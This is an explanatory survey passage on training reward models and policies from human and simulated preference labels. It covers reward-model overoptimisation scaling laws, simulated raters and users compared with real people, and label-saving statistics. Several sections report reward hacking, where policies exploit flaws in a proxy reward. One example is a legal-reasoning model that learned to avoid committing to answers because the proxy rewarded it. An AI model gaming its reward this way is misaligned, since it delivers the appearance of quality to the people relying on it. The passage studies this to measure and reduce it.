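The overall score is the cube root of the three scores' product. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.63, so two high scores cannot make up for a verdict that doesn't follow from the critique. DeCert then trains a reward model to prefer the better of two critiques that reach the same correct verdict. People supply the verdicts but don't give reasons for them.

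Compared with training on verdicts alone, DeCert raised RM-Bench scores by 2.7 and 3.7 points for two models with eight billion parameters. Wang, Liu and colleagues reported gains of 3.1 and 2.2 points with human reasons. On JudgeBench, the gains were 3.7 and 3.5 points with DeCert, and 9.1 and 6.3 with human reasons. The models, training methods and amounts of data differ, so these results don't show which signal is better. They suggest that part of the benefit comes from making a model support its verdict, whoever wrote the reasons. Training one model on the same pairs with each signal would separate this benefit from any that comes from people writing the reasons.

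### How far to trust a stated reason

People's reasons are often incomplete. If a model first lists a real bug that the reviewers missed, then all three of the reviewers' reasons, its reward falls from 1 to 0.64. Pooling several reviewers' comments makes such omissions less common, but it doesn't show which of the listed faults decided the choice. The checklist for the advertisements even includes a fault in the answer people preferred.

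A reviewer may also choose by overall impression and look for reasons afterwards. Wang, Liu and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they say that asking for reasons makes reviewers consider the answers more carefully, which improves the labels. They also found that models ranked similarly on HelpSteer3 and on creative writing, with a rank correlation of 0.85, even though the reviewers were different, so rationale consistency is a fairly stable way to rank models. But both groups of reviewers could share the same habits of justification, so the correlation doesn't show that the reasons caused the choices.

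For some uses, it doesn't matter whether the stated reason caused the person's choice. The advertisements in answer A exceed the character limit either way, and a model that learns to count characters becomes a better judge. With humour or style, there is often no such fact to check. If reviewers call a poem "clichéd" when they mainly dislike its length, a model trained on their comments will learn the wrong thing about what they want.

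The matching adds its own errors. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared two language models as matchers and found that both gave each tested model almost the same average score. Averages over hundreds of pairs can agree even when individual matches are wrong, and two language models can make the same mistakes. Training depends on individual matches, which came from a third, smaller model that was not compared.

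Wang, Wang and colleagues checked their matching against human annotation on only 49 critiques. Using GPT-5-mini to compare main points, they classified 42 correctly, or 86%. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. When the same model judged whether a critique was sound without seeing the human one, it was right only 49% of the time. Human reasons therefore made the model much better at judging critiques, though it was still unreliable.

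None of these tests shows whether a stated reason mattered to the person who gave it. Researchers could find out by editing the answers and asking people to choose again. He and colleagues edited answers to test explanations, but only against a reward model. If reviewers say they rejected the advertisements for being too long, researchers could shorten them to 100 characters and change nothing else. If the reviewers still prefer the other answer just as strongly, length was probably not the reason.

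## Training a policy against a simulated rater

Written reasons can make a reward model a better judge, but people have to write them. A large reward model can instead act as a simulated rater and provide all the preference labels. Asghari and colleagues trained a language model this way, and their best method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard method that used 200,000. The same simulator also judged the results, so the experiment shows that the method learns the simulator's preferences quickly, but not whether people would prefer the answers.

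The gap between a simulated rater and the people it stands in for could matter a great deal because of overoptimisation. In experiments where a large "gold" model stood in for the human, the gold score first rose with training and then fell, while the score the policy was trained on kept rising. High average agreement between the two scores doesn't prevent this. Collecting new labels during training helps, provided they come from the people whose preferences count.

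### How the simulator issues labels

The simulator is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, and trained on real human feedback. It scores two answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into the probability that the first answer is preferred. A program then uses that probability to pick the preferred answer at random, so the labels contain some errors, as human labels do.

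The policy is Gemma, a much smaller language model with nine billion parameters. A second reward model, built from the same Gemma network, learns from the simulator's sampled choices. The policy trains on that model's predictions, not directly on the simulator's scores.

Asghari and colleagues took 202,000 prompts from an internal collection that covers writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. They used 200,000 for training, with one comparison per prompt, and kept 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final test.

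The baseline collects all its labels on answers from the starting policy, fits the reward model, and only then trains the policy. The best method updates both models after every 64 labels, so the labels compare answers from the current policy. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict which answer would win in each possible pair. The program then requests a label for the pair on which their predictions vary most. In one example, the task is to classify a sentence about drinking water as positive or negative. The program would have the simulator compare "positive" with "Neutral", rather than "Positive." with "Positive sentiment."

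With updates this frequent, the performance of earlier methods of this kind collapsed after some number of batches. The usual training signal for an answer is its predicted chance of beating the other answer, minus 0.5. If one answer has a 70% chance, it gets +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number to both. Adding 0.05, for instance, would give +0.25 and −0.15, so training would on balance make the sampled answers more likely. This prevented the collapse, though they don't explain what caused it.

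### What the saving in labels means

At $1.30 per human choice, the price used earlier, 20,000 labels would cost $26,000 instead of $260,000. Choosing informative questions accounts for only part of this saving. The methods that picked questions at random but updated the policy's answers as labels came in also did much better than the baseline.

Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, with one million labels matching a billion under the baseline method. To get this figure, they fit a curve to each method's win rate after n labels:

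w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each method. The tenfold saving in labels was measured, but the thousandfold saving is a guess about how the two curves continue. It requires a 50-fold increase in the method's labels, from 20,000 to one million, to raise the win rate as much as a 5,000-fold increase in the baseline's, from 200,000 to one billion. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts. The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps climbing towards 100%, so the projected saving could change greatly if either method levelled off.

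Both figures depend on the simulator's judgement. The win rate is the average probability, over the 1,000 final prompts, that the simulator would choose the trained policy's answer over the starting policy's. If the simulator favours a confident tone more than people do, a policy that learns this bias will score better, and a method that can learn preferences from a tenth of the labels may learn the bias from a tenth of the labels too. The researchers also developed all the methods by trial and error in this setting, so the methods may suit the simulator better than they would suit people.

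The simulator is also easier to learn from than people in that its random errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the Gemma reward model assumes the same formula. People's errors are unlikely to fit it so well. A program that looks for disagreement between its 100 networks might often pick pairs on which people choose unreliably.

Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are likely to carry over to human raters because Gemini is much larger than Gemma, so the simulated choices are more complex than anything the smaller models do. This is a fair reason to expect the methods to rank the same way with people, but a weaker reason to expect the same tenfold saving, which only an experiment with human raters could confirm. Their count also leaves out the human feedback used to train the simulator.

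### A gold model in the role of the human

Measuring overoptimisation requires both the score the policy trains on and the score it is supposed to improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set up the experiment that most later work follows. It used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" judge because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much.

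The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They optimised a policy against each small model, which they call a proxy, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself doesn't change. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's network. To compare different amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting policy, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

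KL = average of log(P_new(answer) / P_start(answer)), over answers drawn from the new policy

If the starting policy gives each of two answers half the time and the new policy always gives the first, KL is log(1/0.5), or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The results are simplest in terms of d, the square root of KL, which is about 2.4 and 3.2 in these two cases.

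### Two laws for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each kind of optimisation. R is the gold score, with the starting policy at zero:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's mistakes eat into the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n law gives these values:

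| d | Gain (αd) | Loss (βd²) | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 14.4 | −2.4 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 5 here, and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = 10. Beyond that point, the answers are worse than they were without any optimisation.

These constants make the arithmetic easy but describe an unusually robust proxy. Best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach d = 5, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000. A curve with α = 1 peaks within that range only if β is at least 0.16.

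Under the reinforcement learning law, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the maximum score is 1.36, at d = 2.7, and the score reaches zero at d = 7.4. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL than best-of-n sampling for the same effect, so little can be inferred about a safe distance for one method from a safe distance for the other. The researchers acknowledge that the law fails near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

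Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and the law then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The gold model isn't always right either. One of Gao and colleagues' sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scores "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gives it 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer is about a tornado, and its gold score of −0.34 makes this a plain case of overoptimisation. But among 30,000, the top answer is about a pothole, and the gold model gives it 0.55, higher than the correct answer, a sponge. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment leaves out this second source of error, the gap between the labels and what people want. A policy trained against a simulated rater is exposed to this gap as well as to the rater's errors in predicting the labels.

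### How size and data change the curve

Larger proxies are harder to exploit. In both laws, β falls smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's number of parameters. α also changes smoothly with size in the best-of-n law, but it stays almost constant in the reinforcement learning law. Under reinforcement learning, a larger proxy therefore helps mainly by making the decline start later and from a higher peak.

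More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same labels helped much less than adding new ones. Random guessing gives an average penalty of 0.693 per comparison. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

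A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Penalising KL during training, the usual safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

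### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The scaling law for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the law's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. If M is the number of comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

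√min(log M, K)

where K is the largest KL that the developer allows. Allowing a K much above log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Ignoring constants, 1,000 comparisons support a K of about 6.9, or a d of 2.6. Doubling d multiplies K by four, which requires a trillion comparisons.

The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, but log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels log M did slightly better. The tests clearly favour the square root only for larger proxies. The steep fall in the value of extra labels is therefore better established than the exact formula. Each prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Much of the benefit of more data may have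 come from having more prompts. They also found each peak from the gold score, which a developer wouldn't have.

This law does not necessarily contradict the thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues project, because the theory assumes that all comparisons are chosen in advance, while their method chooses each one in light of earlier answers. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive choice, human preferences and the training of a policy to future work.

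Accuracy can start to fall early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning learned to avoid committing to an answer, which the proxy rewarded. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, the proxy's score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The first measurement came at step 15, so accuracy may have risen before that. The three measurements confirm that the proxy's score can rise while accuracy falls, but they are too few to test the law's shape.

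*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of best-of-n and similar methods in which a flawed proxy can make the true score rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### When a small error in the model of the human matters

The Bradley-Terry formula is itself a model of how people choose. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how wrong a learned reward function can be when such a model is slightly wrong. They studied demonstrations rather than comparisons, but the same question arises for simulated raters.

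Hong and colleagues show that a small error in a program's model of a person can, in the worst case, make its inference about what the person likes almost completely wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and likes either high or low numbers. From a single choice, 1, the program infers that the person likes high numbers. But suppose the person likes low numbers and has one odd habit, a very strong attraction to a tiny range of numbers next to 1. If the range is narrow enough, the program's model is almost exactly right about how often the person picks high or low numbers, but the program still infers the opposite of what the person likes. Hong and colleagues prove that any set of demonstrations with continuous actions could have come from a person with habits of this kind.

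The example is contrived, as they point out. The odd habit sits exactly where the program happened to look, and the person would almost never choose a number from that sliver. Under a further condition, the error stays bounded:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL between the person's behaviour and the model of it

The constant c measures how precisely the observed behaviour identifies the reward parameters. If the average KL divergence is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. If c is 0.01, the limit is 2, which is too loose to be useful when the parameters lie between 0 and 1.

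The condition, called strong log-concavity, implies roughly that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine cells, where going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

Neural networks generally violate the condition too. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections gives a network with different parameters and identical outputs, so the data can never identify a single set of parameters. The guarantee suits reward functions with a handful of weights, such as CRED's, and doesn't cover the Gemma reward model. It also limits only the error in the parameters, not the harm a policy does by acting on those parameters. Hong and colleagues note that some environments greatly magnify small errors in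 a reward function.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. They simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning, and recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players often misjudged gravity and crashed. In each case, a more accurate model of the demonstrator led to a more accurate reward. But the "true human" in the Lunar Lander test was a network trained to imitate all ten players together, and the program only had to infer one number, the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its condition fails could get a disastrously wrong reward function without knowing it.

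The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged the learned reward far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because they don't see a larger one further away. A program that assumes the person saw both infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

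### Why high average agreement is not enough

Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy's errors are independent of the gold score, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score during optimisation. Purely random errors like these reduce the real gain but don't make the gold score fall. It falls only if the proxy overrates the particular answers that optimisation favours.

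A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a reward model can rank the worst answer first. A policy chooses among three answers with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. At first it gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% a misleading feature, which has a value of 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others. The three answers therefore score 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

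The reward model correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy, because the third answer is so rare. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means heavier optimisation.

| Optimisation | d | Share of the third answer | Average score | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
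| None | 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.57 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.90 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 1.75 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 1.98 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Light optimisation helps because it mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first. Heavy optimisation makes the policy always give the one answer that the reward model gets badly wrong. The 92% figure was accurate for the starting policy, but it applies to answers that the trained policy no longer gives.

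Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the same argument about simulated environments. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one step that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They propose training the simulator against a policy that searches for the largest gap between the policy's simulated and real results. In control tasks, this reduced errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. A developer could test a simulated rater similarly, by training a policy against it as hard as possible and asking people to judge the policy's answers.

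### Fresh labels during training

The main reply to these worries is that the reward model can be replaced during training. If people keep labeling the policy's new answers, the third answer in the example will appear in the comparisons as soon as it becomes common. People will reject it, and the next reward model will score it lower.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by

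βd log k

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score falls back to zero at d = 7.4 in a single stage. With four stages, it would be 5.1 at the same distance. The four-stage figure is surely too high, because the calculation uses the law at short distances, where the law rises too steeply. The calculation also assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances simply add up.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, with a seven-billion-parameter gold model supplying labels for 1,000 prompts in each round. Overoptimisation fell from round to round, but most of the gains came in the first three, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest, though this may be partly because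 the pooled set was four times as large by the last round. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was also safer than continuing from the latest version, which often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

Some remedies need no new labels. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a policy often exploits narrow peaks in the reward model's score, where a slight change to the answer would make the score drop. They penalise large gradients during training, which steers the policy towards broader peaks, and this worked better than a KL penalty in a range of experiments. As they acknowledge, their theory doesn't rule out broad regions where the reward model is wrong. For example, if a reward model gives every long answer a high score, shortening one slightly will not reveal the mistake.

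Fresh labels can correct such a mistake only if their source doesn't make the same mistake. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues, the new labels came from the model that also defined success. These labels kept the small reward model close to the large one, but they could not have corrected any preference of the large model that people don't share. Correcting those preferences requires people to judge the policy's current answers. At $1.30 per choice, four rounds of 1,000 human comparisons would cost $5,200, a fifth of what it would cost to have people supply the 20,000 labels that came from the simulator.

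## Comparing simulated people with real people and counting the labels saved

Researchers can use a sample of human judgements to measure how closely a stand-in matches people and to correct its errors on average. Comparisons with real people show that simulated people can look accurate overall but be badly wrong about particular tasks and groups. Researchers can use a statistical test to check whether a language model labels about as well as one more person would. When the aim is only to measure an average, such as how often people prefer a new policy's answers, model labels can safely replace some human ones, though usually fewer than half.

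### Customers played by a language model

Developers often test AI agents on simulated users, which are language models that play the person in a conversation. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) checked whether an agent does as well with people as with simulated users. They used retail tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark, in which an agent handles customer service for a shop. The customer has instructions, such as to return a delivered order, and the agent looks up and changes records in a database. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database in exactly the right state and includes all the required information in its replies.

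GPT-4o was the agent throughout. At first it also played the customer, five times per task, and the researchers sorted the tasks into six levels by the number of successes. They chose three tasks from each level. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then took the customer's part in four tasks each. To compare the two kinds of customer, the researchers calculated a calibration error:

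calibration error = sum over levels of (share of human conversations at that level) × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|

With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The simulated average was 50% by design, because the levels run evenly from 0% to 100%. The two averages differ by only about five points because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. Where it succeeded with 60% of simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

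Chance probably accounts for some of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than they looked. Running the simulation again on the chosen tasks would have removed this effect. The gap at the 60% level is harder to explain this way, but it is based on only three tasks.

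The simulation also matched some groups of people better than others:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
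| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap in success between the two US dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. They recruited only White speakers of the first dialect and only Black speakers of the second, so they cannot separate the effect of language from other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Calibration errors for small groups include some noise. Even with a perfect simulation, a group of 40 people would show an error of about five points, because the formula leaves out the direction of each difference, so chance differences add up.

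Conversations with people also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. The agent caused 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, who more often caused the failure themselves. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might fix the agent's execution and overlook its trouble with unclear customers. But some of the human errors may come from the study itself, because the participants had to work from written instructions, while real customers know which order they want to return.

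The agent's measured success rate also depends on the simulator. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### How users react when an assistant disagrees

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones, using about 1,800 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI assistants. In each, the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Huang had language models write the user's next message, and another language model judged whether each message, real or simulated, pushed back against the assistant.

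| Author of the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (about 200 conversations) | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Luna's replies depended much more on whether the assistant was right than real users' replies did. Luna pushed back 16% of the time when the assistant endorsed a belief that a language model rated as correct, and 58% of the time when the belief was rated incorrect. Real users pushed back 12% of the time when the belief was rated incorrect. So Luna often argued against the opinion of the person it was playing. In one conversation, the user claimed that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna explained what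 was wrong with it.

Opus responded to disagreement roughly as people did, but it pushed back more than twice as often. When Huang showed Luna real replies from similar conversations, its overall rate of pushback moved closer to that of real users, but it still reacted the same way to challenges as to endorsements.

These results are less well supported than those of Seshadri and colleagues, because no person labelled the messages under Huang's definitions and the judge was the same model as one of the simulators. Huang tried two other judges. Luna also responded less to disagreement than people did according to one judge's labels, but the other's labels showed almost no difference between Luna and people.

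### Training a simulator with criticism in words

Better training might make simulated people more realistic. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called DITTO on ten tasks, including playing users, students and fictional characters. DITTO writes a reply in character, and a language-model judge scores it and explains what was wrong, for instance that it was too polite. DITTO writes a second reply with this criticism in its prompt. Training makes the higher-scoring replies from both rounds more likely, so that DITTO eventually writes better replies without the criticism.

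The average score over the ten tasks rose from 0.533 to 0.726. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the scores without the verbal criticism, reached 0.678, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on the criticism. On one of the two tests of simulated users, the score rose from 0.469 to 0.863 with scores alone and to 0.930 with both scores and criticism.

It is unclear how much closer this brings DITTO to real people. The criticism came from a language model, so DITTO may partly have learned that model's version of human behaviour, which is a form of overoptimisation. Some of the tasks also reward correct answers to puzzles about what different characters know. People make mistakes on such puzzles, so a simulator with a near-perfect score could be less realistic. A more direct test would be to have DITTO play the customers in Seshadri and colleagues' tasks and see whether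 the calibration error falls.

### From simulated users to simulated raters

A simulated user writes messages over several turns, while a simulated rater reads two finished answers and picks one. Seshadri and colleagues' 15.1-point error therefore does not estimate how often a simulated rater is wrong. Some of the causes of that error, such as following instructions more precisely than people do, may not affect a rater.

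Luna's habit of correcting people could well carry over. A rater that checks facts better than people do will reject persuasive mistakes that people would accept. This helps if the aim is to reward correct answers, but it makes the model worse at predicting what people would choose.

Another study looked at single decisions, which are closer to rating. In an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves. Wang and Hu (2026) put the same questions to open models with up to 72 billion parameters in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* In their main comparison, the best model's rates of reliance differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance varied between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points.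 Assuming that the subject made no difference would have been more accurate, with an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

Stronger models might simulate people better, but size alone may not be enough. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with the results of 15 studies of people. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. These scores are less impressive than they look, because on the tests of behaviour, a simulation in which the experimental change has no effect scores 50.

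### The alternative annotator test

Before using a language model to label data, researchers often report how well it agrees with people, but there is no accepted level of agreement that justifies replacing them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It asks whether the model agrees with a group of people about as well as one of its members does:

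1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the model labels the same items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, she measures how well the model's label agrees with the remaining people's labels, and how well the absent person's label agrees with them.
3. She calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the absent person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
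4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. She repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

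Suppose three experts label 100 items. Compared with one of them, the model does better on 15 items, worse on 20, and ties on 65. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 0.80 and the expert's is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the model's share has to be significantly above 0.65, and it is (p is about 0.007). If the same happens with a second expert, the model passes, although both experts did slightly better than the model. With an allowance of 0.1, the threshold would be 0.75, and the model's share would not be significantly above it. The conclusion depends on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to give up for cheaper labels.

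Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, at least one model passed on eight of them. None passed on MT-Bench, the dataset most like preference labelling, in which experts choose the better of two conversations. This doesn't prove that the models were worse than the experts. Most items had labels from only about two experts, who agreed with each other 66% of the time, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the test rarely reaches a significant result when people disagree this much.

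The test also works best when the same people label every item, which is uncommon in large preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether this meaningfully lowers agreement among the labels. In its experiments on real data, language models passed in about half of the cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

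### What passing does not show

A model passes by agreeing with people, so it can pass even if it makes the same mistakes they do. It can also pass overall but do badly on part of the task. When models assessed images of skin lesions, they all passed on questions about colour but had trouble with shape. Differences between the participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study also suggest that a model that passes with one group of people may not pass with another.

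The test also favours the majority view, which is a problem for reward learning. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority's label gets the highest possible score. But such labels would never show anyone choosing the worse answer, so a reward model trained on them would overestimate the gap between the answers' rewards. Asghari and colleagues' simulator avoids this problem by sampling labels from predicted probabilities, if those probabilities are right.

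Finally, the test covers only the kind of items that people labelled, not the new answers that a policy produces as it trains.

### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

A stand-in that fails the test can still be useful for measuring an average. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of 10,000 answers people would approve of. The simplest approach is to have a model judge them all, but this carries the model's bias into the result. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), confidence intervals calculated this way missed the true value. The method that the paper proposes also has people judge a small random sample, and uses their verdicts to correct the average:

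estimate = H + λ × (M_rest − M_checked)

H is the share of the checked answers that people approve of. M_checked is the share of those answers that the model approves of, and M_rest is the share it approves of among the answers that nobody checked. The weight λ controls how much the model's verdicts count.

Suppose people approve of 64 out of 100 answers, while the model approves of 72 of the same answers and 70% of the rest. The model's higher rate on the 100 answers suggests that they were slightly better than usual, so the human figure is probably a little too high. With λ = 1, the estimate is 64 + (70 − 72), or 62%. This works even if the model approves of far too many answers, because the difference between its approval rates on the two sets averages out to zero over many random samples.

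A weight of 1 can do more harm than good. If the correlation between the model's verdicts and people's is only 0.3, and both vary equally, 100 human labels become as informative as 71 would be without the model. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adjusts the weight to the quality of the model's verdicts. With the ideal weight and unlimited model labels, the gain depends only on the correlation ρ:

value of n human labels = n / (1 − ρ²)

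A correlation of 0.6 makes 100 human labels worth about 156, since 1 / (1 − 0.36) is 1.56. With only 1,000 model labels, they would be worth about 149. The table also shows how often the model would have to agree with people to reach each correlation, assuming people choose each of two options half the time and the model is wrong equally often on both.

| Correlation | Agreement | What 100 human labels are worth | Human labels needed to do the work of 100 |
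| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 65% | 110 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 156 | 64 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 196 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 526 | 19 |

The table does not apply to Wehner and colleagues' proxy-human model because its correlation of 0.60 was with a reward function's output, not with human judgements.

Disagreement among people also limits the gain. If 73% of people choose the better answer in every pair, a model that always identifies that answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 73% of the time. Its correlation with that person's choices is 0.46, so 100 human labels combined with the model's predictions are worth only 127 human labels alone.

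When developers compare two systems, the model needs to predict the difference between them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the model's score differences and people's. For example, a model might predict people's scores for each translation quite accurately by giving lower scores to translations of long sentences, which are hard to translate well. But it saves no labels in the comparison if it cannot predict which of two translations of the same sentence is better.

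### Why a weaker judge can at most halve the labels

New models are the ones that developers most need to evaluate, and they may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this limits the saving. Their theorem covers yes-or-no scores, such as whether an answer is right. The condition is

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the true scores ≤ evaluated model's average score

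If this condition holds, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of human labels. No unbiased method that uses randomly chosen labels can do better, however many verdicts the judge provides. When every question has two possible answers, the judge's agreement equals its accuracy, and the condition means the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

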